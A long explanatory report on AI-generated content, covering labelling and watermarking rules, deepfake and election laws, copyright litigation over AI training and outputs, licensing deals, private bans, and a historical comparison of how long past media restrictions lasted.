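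California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. The hidden mark must include the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. An amendment passed in 2025 added duties for platforms with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, they must show users where a file came from and may not knowingly strip the data showing its origin.

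New York's law applies only to advertising. Advertisers must disclose a synthetic performer if they know their advertisement contains one. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks human but isn't recognizable as a particular real performer. Other New York laws cover copies of real actors. Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are advertisements for films and games if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the film or game does. The fines are probably smaller than the fee for a human actor in a national campaign.

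China gives duties to more parties. AI companies must put a notice on content that could mislead the public and write a hidden label into the file. The national standard requires the height of an image label's text to be at least 5 per cent of the image's shorter side, and allows audio to be labelled with "AI" in Morse code. Platforms must read the hidden labels and mark posts to match. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may remove or forge a label. Users can request an unlabelled copy if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must then keep a record for at least six months. In February 2026 China's internet regulator said it had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items for breaking labelling rules.

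### How labels and marks fail

A visible label is a caption, logo or spoken notice. It needs no special equipment, but the maker must add it, and anyone can cut it out. Within about a week of OpenAI launching its Sora 2 video generator in 2025, websites were offering to remove the moving logo from its videos. Visible labels therefore work best for people who don't want to deceive.

A machine-readable mark is information that software can find but people normally cannot. Metadata, for example, is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. C2PA, an industry standard for these records, adds a digital signature so that software can tell if anybody has altered the record. Google is working to adopt and promote C2PA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). However, a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many sites delete metadata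 when they compress an upload.

A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a picture it consists of tiny changes to the pixels. In text, one common method uses a secret key to sort words into favoured and unfavoured ones, then nudges the generator towards the favoured ones whenever several would fit. A detector with the key counts them. If ordinary writing uses favoured words half the time, then *g* favoured words out of *n* give a score of

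*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

If the watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50 to 60 per cent, a 100-word text scores 2, which about one in 44 ordinary texts would also reach. A 400-word text scores 4, which only about one in 30,000 would reach. Short texts are therefore hard to identify. A thorough paraphrase removes most of the pattern even from long ones.

Some writers feared that watermarking would make AI prose worse. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers compared nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that users rated watermarked and ordinary text about equally. Experts again rejected the complaint when Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

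Hidden marks help only people who check for them. The AI Act requires providers to make detection possible and to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean when a person opens the detector to check a file. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Until a common detector exists, each provider may offer its own, so a suspicious reader might have to try several. The Act also leaves out platforms that only host other people's files. The Commission encourages these platforms to preserve the marks but cannot fine them under Article 50 for deleting the marks.

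A file without a mark may still be AI-generated, because its maker may have removed the mark or run a downloadable model with the marking switched off.

### What the tests have found

Most published tests predate the EU duty, and it is too early for any study of compliance since 2 December. For *Missing the Mark* (2025), Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38 per cent and adequate visible labels in 18 per cent. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in the description below it.

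Watermarks are less likely to be lost by accident, but removing them deliberately is not much harder. In a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the pictures. The entrants were specialists working on a limited set of schemes, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do. However, specialists can package such methods as software that others can use.

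Detecting unmarked AI content is not an adequate substitute for marking it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online. A standard measure of accuracy was 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets. People are also unreliable. A 2024 review of 56 studies by Alexander Diel and colleagues put human accuracy at about 56 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Generators have improved since those studies.

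The most recent compliance figure comes from the American midterm elections. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI.

Many of those videos probably broke no law. No federal statute requires such a disclosure, and most state laws cover only deceptive depictions close to an election, while some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. The figure does show that campaigns seldom volunteer a label. They have a reason not to, because researchers at New York University found in 2024 that a label made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the advertisement. In 1992, film studios likewise feared that labels would put off their customers.

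### Intimate images

Laws against sharing somebody's intimate pictures without consent are older than deepfakes. New Jersey passed the first in 2004, and South Carolina became the last state to pass one in 2025. Arizona's 2014 law was so broad that booksellers and photographers sued, and the state agreed in 2015 not to enforce it. Legislators passed a narrower law in 2016. A Texas appeals court struck down the Texas law in 2018, but the state's highest criminal court restored it in 2021 by reading it more narrowly.

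Between 2019 and 2022, the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana upheld their states' laws against sharing private images without consent. The Vermont court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a limit on speech to be the narrowest way to achieve a compelling aim. The court found that the law passed because it covered only private images shared without consent and with intent to harm, and exempted matters of public interest.

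This reasoning fits deepfakes imperfectly, because a fake nude reveals no private fact. The best reply to this objection is that the victim suffers much the same humiliation. A label would not help her either. This matters in court because the usual objection to a speech ban is that a notice would have been enough.

Judges might respond to AI content rules as they did to an earlier law on synthetic images of children. In 1996 Congress banned pictures that merely appeared to show a child in a sexual situation. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2002 because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. Congress passed a narrower law in 2003, limited mainly to obscene images, and prosecutors now use it against people who make such pictures with AI. The ban therefore counts as replaced after six years, and its successor as still in force after 23.

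The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors believed was the first conviction under the act. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

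The removal rule resembles the copyright takedown system but gives the person who posted the image less protection. The person requesting removal signs an unsworn statement of good faith, and the Act gives the poster no counter-notice procedure. EFF opposed the rule for these reasons, and a false request could remove a lawful news photograph. But a counter-notice would let an abuser put the picture back up while the victim looked for a lawyer.

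The EU restricts AI tools as well as the images they make. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added a ban to the AI Act, effective 2 December, on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Users are liable only if they set out to make such images. The ban does not cover cartoons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content.

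On the afternoon the EU's ban began, nine of the ten most visited "nudification" sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site offline was governed by Estonian law. Green members of the European Parliament, who want faster enforcement, commissioned the analysis. A first-day count mostly shows that the operators did not withdraw voluntarily. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, which is a promising approach if regulators cannot act against the operators directly. American comics wholesalers similarly enforced the Comics Code by refusing to carry comics that its reviewers had rejected.

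### Election deepfakes

About 28 American states had laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025. California passed its best-known ones after Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video in July 2024, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed three bills:

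- Assembly Bill 2839 banned anyone from knowingly spreading deceptive election deepfakes in the 120 days before a vote, and let people who received one sue.
- Assembly Bill 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.
- Assembly Bill 2355 required political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements.

Kohls sued the same day. On 2 October, 15 days after Newsom signed the bills, Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck the law down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections. The First Amendment protects even false political statements unless they fall into a narrow exception such as defamation or fraud. Mendez thought California could have relied on older defamation and fraud laws and on rebuttals from the candidates. Parodies were legal under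 AB 2839 only with a notice as large as the largest other text in the video, which Kohls said would fill his whole screen.

Mendez struck down AB 2655, the rule for platforms, in the same month for a different reason. He held that it was overridden by Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. State legislators may be able to write a narrower law after a free speech ruling, but they cannot amend a federal statute.

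In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law, which carried criminal penalties, after the satirical website The Babylon Bee sued. Minnesota's law survived its first challenge in January 2025, when a judge refused to block it because it did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and because the state legislator who had sued with him had waited too long to claim an emergency. The judge also threw out testimony by the state's expert on misinformation, who had used GPT-4o to prepare it and had not noticed that some of the references were invented.

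These rulings resemble earlier ones on false political speech. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures, and in 2016 another struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. Both courts doubted that officials should decide which political claims were true. Deepfake laws still require judges to separate deception from satire, but they can avoid some of the difficulty of deciding what is true, because it is usually easier to establish whether a candidate said certain words than whether a policy would raise taxes.

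The narrowest of the three California laws, AB 2355, has drawn much less opposition. It requires committees that already report to the state to add a notice to their advertisements, but doesn't ban anything. An earlier California law, passed in 2019, was due to expire in 2023, but legislators later extended it to 1 January 2027.

Counting Hawaii and California as two failures out of 28 states would be misleading. Opponents usually sue over the broadest laws first. Few prosecutions have been reported under the remaining laws, so some may already be dormant.

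### Delays and federal pre-emption

| Rule | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU machine-readable marks | Four-month delay for existing systems | July 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Start moved from 1 January to 2 August 2026 | October 2025 |
| South Korea's AI labels | Law took effect, but with no fines for at least a year | January 2026 |
| India's AI labels | Government dropped a draft rule that labels fill 10% of an image | February 2026 |
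| Federal rule on AI in broadcast political advertisements | Regulator proposed it in July 2024 but did not adopt it | Lapsed |
| California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | Blocked after 15 days, then struck down | October 2024, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 (platforms) | Struck down under Section 230 | August 2025 |
| Hawaii's election deepfake law | Struck down | January 2026 |

The labelling laws have been delayed but not repealed. In Europe, the Commission had asked for the grace period for marking AI-generated content to last until 2 February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, but legislators shortened it by two months. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control by 16 months, to December 2027. The delay for marking was shorter partly because companies already had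 working tools, whereas the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

The largest threat to the US state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, the day New York's governor signed the synthetic performer law, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

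An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a year later Congress had not passed a statute to do so. Until it does, the task force has to defeat state laws one lawsuit at a time. The order also told officials to exempt child-safety laws from the pre-emption bill they were to draft for Congress. State bans on sexual deepfakes of minors are therefore safer than state disclosure laws.

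## AI-generated content: copyright rulings, licences and private bans

Copyright law raises three separate questions about AI-generated content: whether a developer needs permission to copy existing works for training, whether an output is too close to one of those works, and whether anyone owns the output. Training can be lawful even if a particular output infringes, and an output that doesn't infringe may still have no copyright owner.

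### Copying works to train a model

To build a text generator, a developer copies a huge collection of writing and adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. Users never see the copies. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that as of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether this copying is fair use.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies in the same week of June 2025, for conflicting reasons. The first case concerned books that Anthropic had collected to train its Claude models. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Judge William Alsup decided that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought for a permanent library. Stocking the same library with pirated copies was not. Alsup compared the authors'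 fear of competition from machine-written books to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California rejected that comparison in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites known as shadow libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but said that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases.

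#### The market-flood argument

Chhabria's reasoning starts from the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the original's market. Judges usually ask whether people will take the copy instead of the original. A model trained on romance novels may never reproduce one, but its users can generate any number of new ones. Readers may buy these instead of the novels it was trained on, or may never find the originals in a crowded online shop. Chhabria called this indirect substitution and held that it counts as market harm. He reasoned that one person with a model can produce countless competing works, far faster than a pupil who learned from books could write them.

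The thirteen authors lost because they had hardly mentioned this argument. Chhabria listed the evidence he would have needed:

- that Llama in particular, and not just some AI model, could write such books;
- that those books competed with the plaintiffs' own;
- how many sales the plaintiffs had lost or would lose;
- how much worse the threat was than it would be from a model trained without copyrighted books.

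The last item is probably the hardest to prove, because it requires a comparison with a model that may not exist. Meta's expert found no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales after Llama 3 came out. Chhabria expected news articles and lesser-known biographies to be more exposed to harm than *The Catcher in the Rye*.

EFF (2026) calls the market-flood argument the latest copyright panic and compares it to Sousa's warning about the player piano. It argues that copyright punishes infringement, not competition, and that if owners could object to any new work in the same genre, they would control styles and plots that nobody owns. Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’*, add historical cases. Publishers feared that paperbacks would drive out serious authors, but paperback rights became a new source of income for those authors. Slater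 and Sinnreich also cite an estimate that more music now comes out in a day than in the whole of 1989, while old song catalogues have risen in value.

These examples show that whole markets survived, but not whether particular authors lost sales. None of the earlier machines could write a book. Slater used to lead Google's information policy team, so he is not a neutral historian. Sousa is an awkward example for EFF because, although he was wrong that recordings would weaken the "national throat", Congress accepted his claim for payment in 1909, and record companies still pay royalties.

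Recent figures from music suggest that a large supply of AI-generated work need not attract much demand. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of its uploads on peak days, yet they account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). That share is small partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. Universal told investors in spring 2026 that it saw no sign that AI was materially diluting its royalties, a statement Anthropic quoted in court against music publishers, including Universal's, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

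The publishers' case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, may be the first to test the flood argument on a fuller record. Judge Eumi Lee was due to hear it on 21 October 2026, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

#### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Ross Intelligence had trained its search engine for lawyers partly on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's Westlaw database. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

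The Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright because editors had chosen what to include and how to word it. They found Ross's use of them unfair because the company wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for much the same purpose. Ross had shown its customers none of the headnotes, but the judges considered training an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

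The judges also noted that Ross's system could not generate original expression, so a court could rule differently on chatbots. The licence market was only one of the factors, so Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes too far in reading the ruling as a general bar on training wherever such a market is emerging.

The ruling's treatment of lost licence fees is the part most likely to matter for chatbots. Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to outsiders for training, but the court counted harm to a market that was "rapidly developing". Chhabria had refused to count such fees because the argument is circular. An owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is what the court must decide. According to Brittain (2025), Lee similarly declined in March 2025 to define a licence market while fair use was unsettled. Every licence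 an AI company signs now gives owners better evidence that the market exists.

#### Europe

EU law has no general fair use defence. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved the right in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. Hamburg's appeal court relied on exceptions of this kind in December 2025 when it rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded his picture while compiling a training dataset.

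In November 2025, courts in London and Munich disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the image generator was itself an infringing copy. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model stored none of Getty's photographs. On 11 November, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion in a case that GEMA, the German songwriters' collecting society, brought against OpenAI. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word from simple prompts. The judges concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even if only as probabilities, and that the data mining exception does not cover such storage.

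The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1908, when it decided that a piano roll was not a copy because nobody could read it as music. The two recent cases also differ in their facts, since the Munich court had evidence of memorized songs and the London court was considering a model as a whole. In 2025 a Hungarian court hearing a publisher's case against Google asked the EU's top court to rule on training and chatbot output.

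### Outputs that resemble existing works

An output infringes if it copies a substantial part of a protected work, regardless of whether the training was lawful. This issue was easy to decide in *Kadrey* because Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so models memorize them more readily. In *Concord*, the publishers also say that Anthropic earns money whenever a user obtains their lyrics. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported that Judge Lee let that claim go forward in October 2025.

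Famous characters are even easier to reproduce. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of Darth Vader, Shrek and others. The principle of the Air Pirates case, that copyright protects the look of a cartoon character, supports their claim. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan because its users could generate the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

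It is an open question whether the user or the AI company makes an infringing copy. OpenAI told the Munich court that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The judges disagreed because the prompts were simple and the words came from the model. A user who works hard to make a model reproduce a text might be held responsible.

### Who owns what a generator makes

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author, and the Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The court noted that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to heirs, which makes no sense for a machine. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

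Most people who use a generator want the copyright for themselves, which is a harder case. In its first important decision on the question, in February 2023, the Copyright Office ruled that Kris Kashtanova held the copyright in the text of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its pictures, but not in the pictures, which Midjourney had made. The Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone give a user too little control over the result to qualify for copyright. People can protect what they add, such as retouching or a creative selection of images.

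The strongest objection to this rule is that photographers also use a machine to make their images. The US Supreme Court upheld copyright for photographs in 1884, in a case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and light. A Beijing court reasoned similarly in November 2023, when it protected an AI image because its maker had refined it with many prompts and settings. In the United States, though, the rule discourages publishers from relying on raw AI output, since a rival may copy it for free.

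### From lawsuits to licences

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz* is the largest payment so far. According to Mills, it received final court approval in July 2026 and required the company to destroy the pirated files. It covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a jury could have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion. Alsup had already held that training was lawful, so the settlement compensated for piracy and gave Anthropic no licence for the future.

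In music, some lawsuits have ended in licensing deals. The three major record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Warner settled with both in November, and each settlement included a licence for a new service. Udio stopped letting users download their songs before its relaunch, but after they protested, it gave them 48 hours to download old ones. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads.

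The companies have not published their prices, but the structure of their deals is fairly clear. A record company licenses a catalogue of recordings for training, and a publisher or collecting society separately licenses the compositions. The AI service pays a lump sum, a share of its revenue, or both. Warner's deals let artists decide whether users may imitate their names and voices. Because one contract covers a whole catalogue, these deals avoid the main difficulty of sample clearance, where each owner wants a share of the same song.

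Dividing the money is harder, because every song in the training set changes the weights slightly and nobody can reliably say which ones produced a given output. Under GEMA's proposed licence, an AI company would pay 30 per cent of its net income from the service. If that income were €50 million, songwriters and publishers would get €15 million, or €1.50 a song if it were split equally among ten million songs. Dividing it by popularity would send most of it to famous songs. Stim, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, launched a licence in September 2025 that requires software to estimate each song's influence. What performers receive depends on their record contracts.

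Owners can refuse these licences, which they could not do under the 1909 rule, and the deals can collapse. Disney, which pursued the Air Pirates for most of a decade, agreed in December 2025 to let users of OpenAI's Sora put more than 200 of its characters in their own videos. The deal ended when OpenAI closed Sora a few months later.

Chhabria expected that developers who lost on fair use would usually pay, because they could buy licences instead of stopping. Meta had considered spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but found that most publishers did not hold the rights, and only one quoted a price.

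### Matching faces and voices

Copyright does not protect a voice. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and the Weeknd. To get it off YouTube, Universal relied on a short sample in the recording, another producer's spoken tag, because it owned no copyright in Drake's voice.

In October 2025, YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators who earn money on the site. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, does the same for faces in new uploads, and flags close matches. The creator reviews the matches and can ask for removal, but YouTube makes the decision and considers whether the video is parody. At launch, the tool covered only faces.

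A face is harder to match than a recording because it looks different in every video. YouTube receives about 20 million uploads a day, so even a system that wrongly matched a given face in one video per million would send each enrolled person about 20 false alarms a day. Many correct matches are also genuine clips of the person. Automatic blocking, which Content ID offers copyright owners, would therefore be risky for faces.

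The person whose face is used therefore controls little beyond the request, and the platform holds the biometric data. Spotify's September 2025 rule requires no enrolment and bans vocal imitations that the artist has not authorized, but the artist or a representative usually has to report them.

### Private bans and their early record

Many private rules on AI content are older than the laws. Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated pictures in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, and reopened in March with a ban on such stories.

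Some large organizations relaxed their AI restrictions within a year. In mid-2023, Valve, which runs the computer game shop Steam, rejected games with AI-made art unless the developer could show rights to the training data. In January 2024 it began accepting most such games if developers disclosed the AI content. The journal *Science* banned AI-written text in January 2023 and allowed it with disclosure that November.

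New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023. The chancellor lifted the block in May, saying the schools had reacted out of fear. In September 2026 the city banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). Los Angeles had introduced its own AI chatbot for students in 2024 and withdrawn it within months.

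Groups of artists and writers have tightened their rules on AI. San Diego Comic-Con's art show had accepted AI pictures if they were not for sale, but banned them in January 2026 after artists complained. In December 2025 the organization behind the Nebula Awards, for science fiction and fantasy, said that authors who had used AI could compete if they disclosed it. Members protested, and within days it excluded any work written even partly by AI. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely with AI.

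Archive of Our Own has no such ban. Its organization worries more about fans' stories becoming training data. When somebody posted a dataset of 12.6 million works from the archive in 2025, the organization's lawyers used a copyright takedown notice, which companies had long used against fans, to have the file removed.

| Rule | Began | What happened next | Years in force by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
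| Getty ban on AI images | September 2022 | No reversal reported | 4.2 |
| New York schools' ChatGPT block | January 2023 | Lifted in May 2023 | 0.4 |
| *Science* ban on AI text | January 2023 | Replaced by disclosure | 0.8 |
| *Clarkesworld* ban | February 2023 | No reversal reported | 3.8 |
| Steam's refusal of AI art | June 2023 | Replaced by disclosure | 0.6 |
| YouTube's label for realistic AI video | March 2024 | No reversal reported | 2.7 |
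| Deezer's label and exclusion from recommendations | June 2025 | Tightened with a filter for listeners | 1.5 |
| Comic-Con art show ban | January 2026 | No reversal reported | 0.9 |
| Bandcamp ban | January 2026 | No reversal reported | 0.9 |

Three of the nine rules ended or gave way to a milder one in 15.8 rule-years, a rate of about 0.19 per rule-year. All three did so in their first year, so the rate was about 0.4 in first years (7.6 rule-years) and zero after that (8.2 rule-years). The school bans of September 2026 are too new to change these figures much.

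The list is short and covers only well-known rules. It probably overstates the early risk, because newspapers are more likely to report a reversal than a rule that stays the same. All three rules that ended were made in the first half of 2023, when organizations were reacting to ChatGPT within weeks of first seeing it. The figures therefore cannot be used to separate the risk of a rule being new from the risk of its having been written in a hurry that year.

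## Which past restrictions lasted, and why

The private rules on AI content are at most four years old, but many older restrictions have had decades to fail. Of the 39 restrictions in the table below, 21 are still in force, nine have ended, five went dormant and four were replaced.

"Years" counts only the time when somebody applied the rule, so Canada's crime comics ban is listed as six years. The ground is the rule's purpose. Moral rules restrict sex, crime or violence, ownership rules protect copyright or an author's moral rights, and labelling rules let a work circulate as long as it carries a notice. Copyright owners appear under two kinds of enforcer, because an owner who can cite a statute or a precedent has a much stronger position than one who only sends letters or announces a policy.

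| Restriction | Applied | Years | Ground | Enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for recording songs | 1909– | 117 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
| Hollywood Production Code | 1934–1968 | 34 | Morals | Industry | Replaced |
| First comics publishers' code | 1948–1950 | 2 | Morals | Industry | Ended |
| French law on publications for the young | 1949– | 77 | Morals | Officials | In force |
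| Canadian crime comics ban | 1949–1955 | 6 | Morals | Officials | Dormant, repealed 2018 |
| Comics Code | 1954–2011 | 56 | Morals | Industry | Ended |
| Los Angeles County crime comics ban | c. 1955–1959 | 4 | Morals | Officials | Ended |
| British harmful publications Act | 1955–1970 | 15 | Morals | Officials | Dormant |
| Jack Benny ruling on parody | 1956–1978 | 22 | Ownership | Owner (law) | Replaced |
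| US film ratings | 1968– | 58 | Labelling | Industry | In force |
| Air Pirates ruling on characters | 1978– | 48 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
| Lucasfilm rule on explicit stories | 1981–c. 2000 | 19 | Morals | Owner (own policy) | Dormant |
| Parental Advisory mark | 1985– | 41 | Labelling | Industry | In force |
| US label on altered films | 1988–1991 | 3 | Labelling | Officials | Ended |
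| Obscenity ruling on a 2 Live Crew album | 1990–1992 | 2 | Morals | Officials | Ended |
| US sample clearance | 1991– | 35 | Ownership | Industry | In force |
| French ruling against colorization | 1991– | 35 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
| *X-Files* group's story labels | 1994–c. 2002 | 8 | Labelling | Website | Replaced |
| US game ratings | 1994– | 32 | Labelling | Industry | In force |
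| US copyright takedowns | 1998– | 28 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
| US ban on breaking encryption | 2000– | 26 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
| Warner's letters to Potter sites | 2000–2001 | 0.2 | Ownership | Owner (own policy) | Ended |
| Anne Rice's fan fiction ban | 2000–2012 | 12 | Ownership | Owner (own policy) | Ended |
| Rowling's rule on adult stories | 2002–c. 2010 | 8 | Morals | Owner (own policy) | Dormant |
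| FanFiction.net's adult ban | 2002– | 24 | Morals | Website | In force |
| German ban on recognizable samples | 2002–2021 | 18.5 | Ownership | Owner (law) | Ended |
| EMI's ban on *The Grey Album* | 2004 | 0.1 | Ownership | Owner (own policy) | Dormant |
| Chinese obscenity thresholds | 2004– | 22 | Morals | Officials | In force |
| *Bridgeport* ruling on samples | 2005– | 21 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
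| LiveJournal's mass suspensions | 2007 | 0 | Morals | Website | Ended |
| YouTube's Content ID | 2007– | 19 | Ownership | Website | In force |
| Archive of Our Own's warnings | 2009– | 17 | Labelling | Website | In force |
| Blocking of *Downfall* parodies | 2010 | 0.5 | Ownership | Owner (own policy) | Replaced |
| Israeli retouching label | 2013– | 14 | Labelling | Officials | In force, use unclear |
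| *Star Trek* fan film limits | 2016– | 10 | Ownership | Owner (own policy) | In force |
| French retouching label | 2017– | 9 | Labelling | Officials | In force, use unclear |
| Chinese block on Archive of Our Own | 2020– | 7 | Morals | Officials | In force |
| EU duty to block uploads | 2021– | 5 | Ownership | Owner (law) | In force |
| Norwegian retouching label | 2022– | 4 | Labelling | Officials | In force |

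Dates marked "c." are guesses. If all three guessed end dates were ten years later, the overall rate at which restrictions ended would fall only from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent a year.

The table omits some restrictions because nobody has recorded when officials stopped using them. These include the 26 American state and territorial laws on comics and the police lists of 1948. The table also omits lawsuits that each decided the outcome for a single work, and Japan's 2018 change to copyright prosecutions, which exempts most fan comics.

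### Shares and ending rates

The strict count below treats every dormant or replaced rule as having ended. The lenient count treats a dormant rule as continuing while it remains on paper. It tracks a replaced rule until its replacement but doesn't record that as an ending, since makers still faced a restriction afterwards. Canada's ban ends in 1955 under the strict count and in 2018 under the lenient one.

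| Group | In force (strict) | Rule-years (strict) | Endings (strict) | Yearly ending rate (strict) | Lasted (lenient) | Yearly ending rate (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morals | 4 of 14 | 276 | 10 | 3.6% | 8 of 14 | 1.4% |
| Ownership | 10 of 16 | 397 | 6 | 1.5% | 13 of 16 | 0.7% |
| Labelling | 7 of 9 | 186 | 2 | 1.1% | 8 of 9 | 0.5% |
| Officials | 6 of 11 | 163 | 5 | 3.1% | 7 of 11 | 1.4% |
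| Owner (law) | 7 of 9 | 321 | 2 | 0.6% | 8 of 9 | 0.3% |
| Owner (own policy) | 1 of 7 | 50 | 6 | 12.0% | 5 of 7 | 1.8% |
| Industry | 4 of 7 | 258 | 3 | 1.2% | 5 of 7 | 0.8% |
| Website | 3 of 5 | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | 4 of 5 | 1.5% |
| **All** | **21 of 39** | **859** | **18** | **2.1%** | **29 of 39** | **1.0%** |

Between 54 and 74 per cent of the restrictions lasted, depending on whether replaced and dormant rules count as lasting. Including either group alone gives 64 per cent. The choice matters most for owners' own policies, because companies tend to stop enforcing a policy without withdrawing it.

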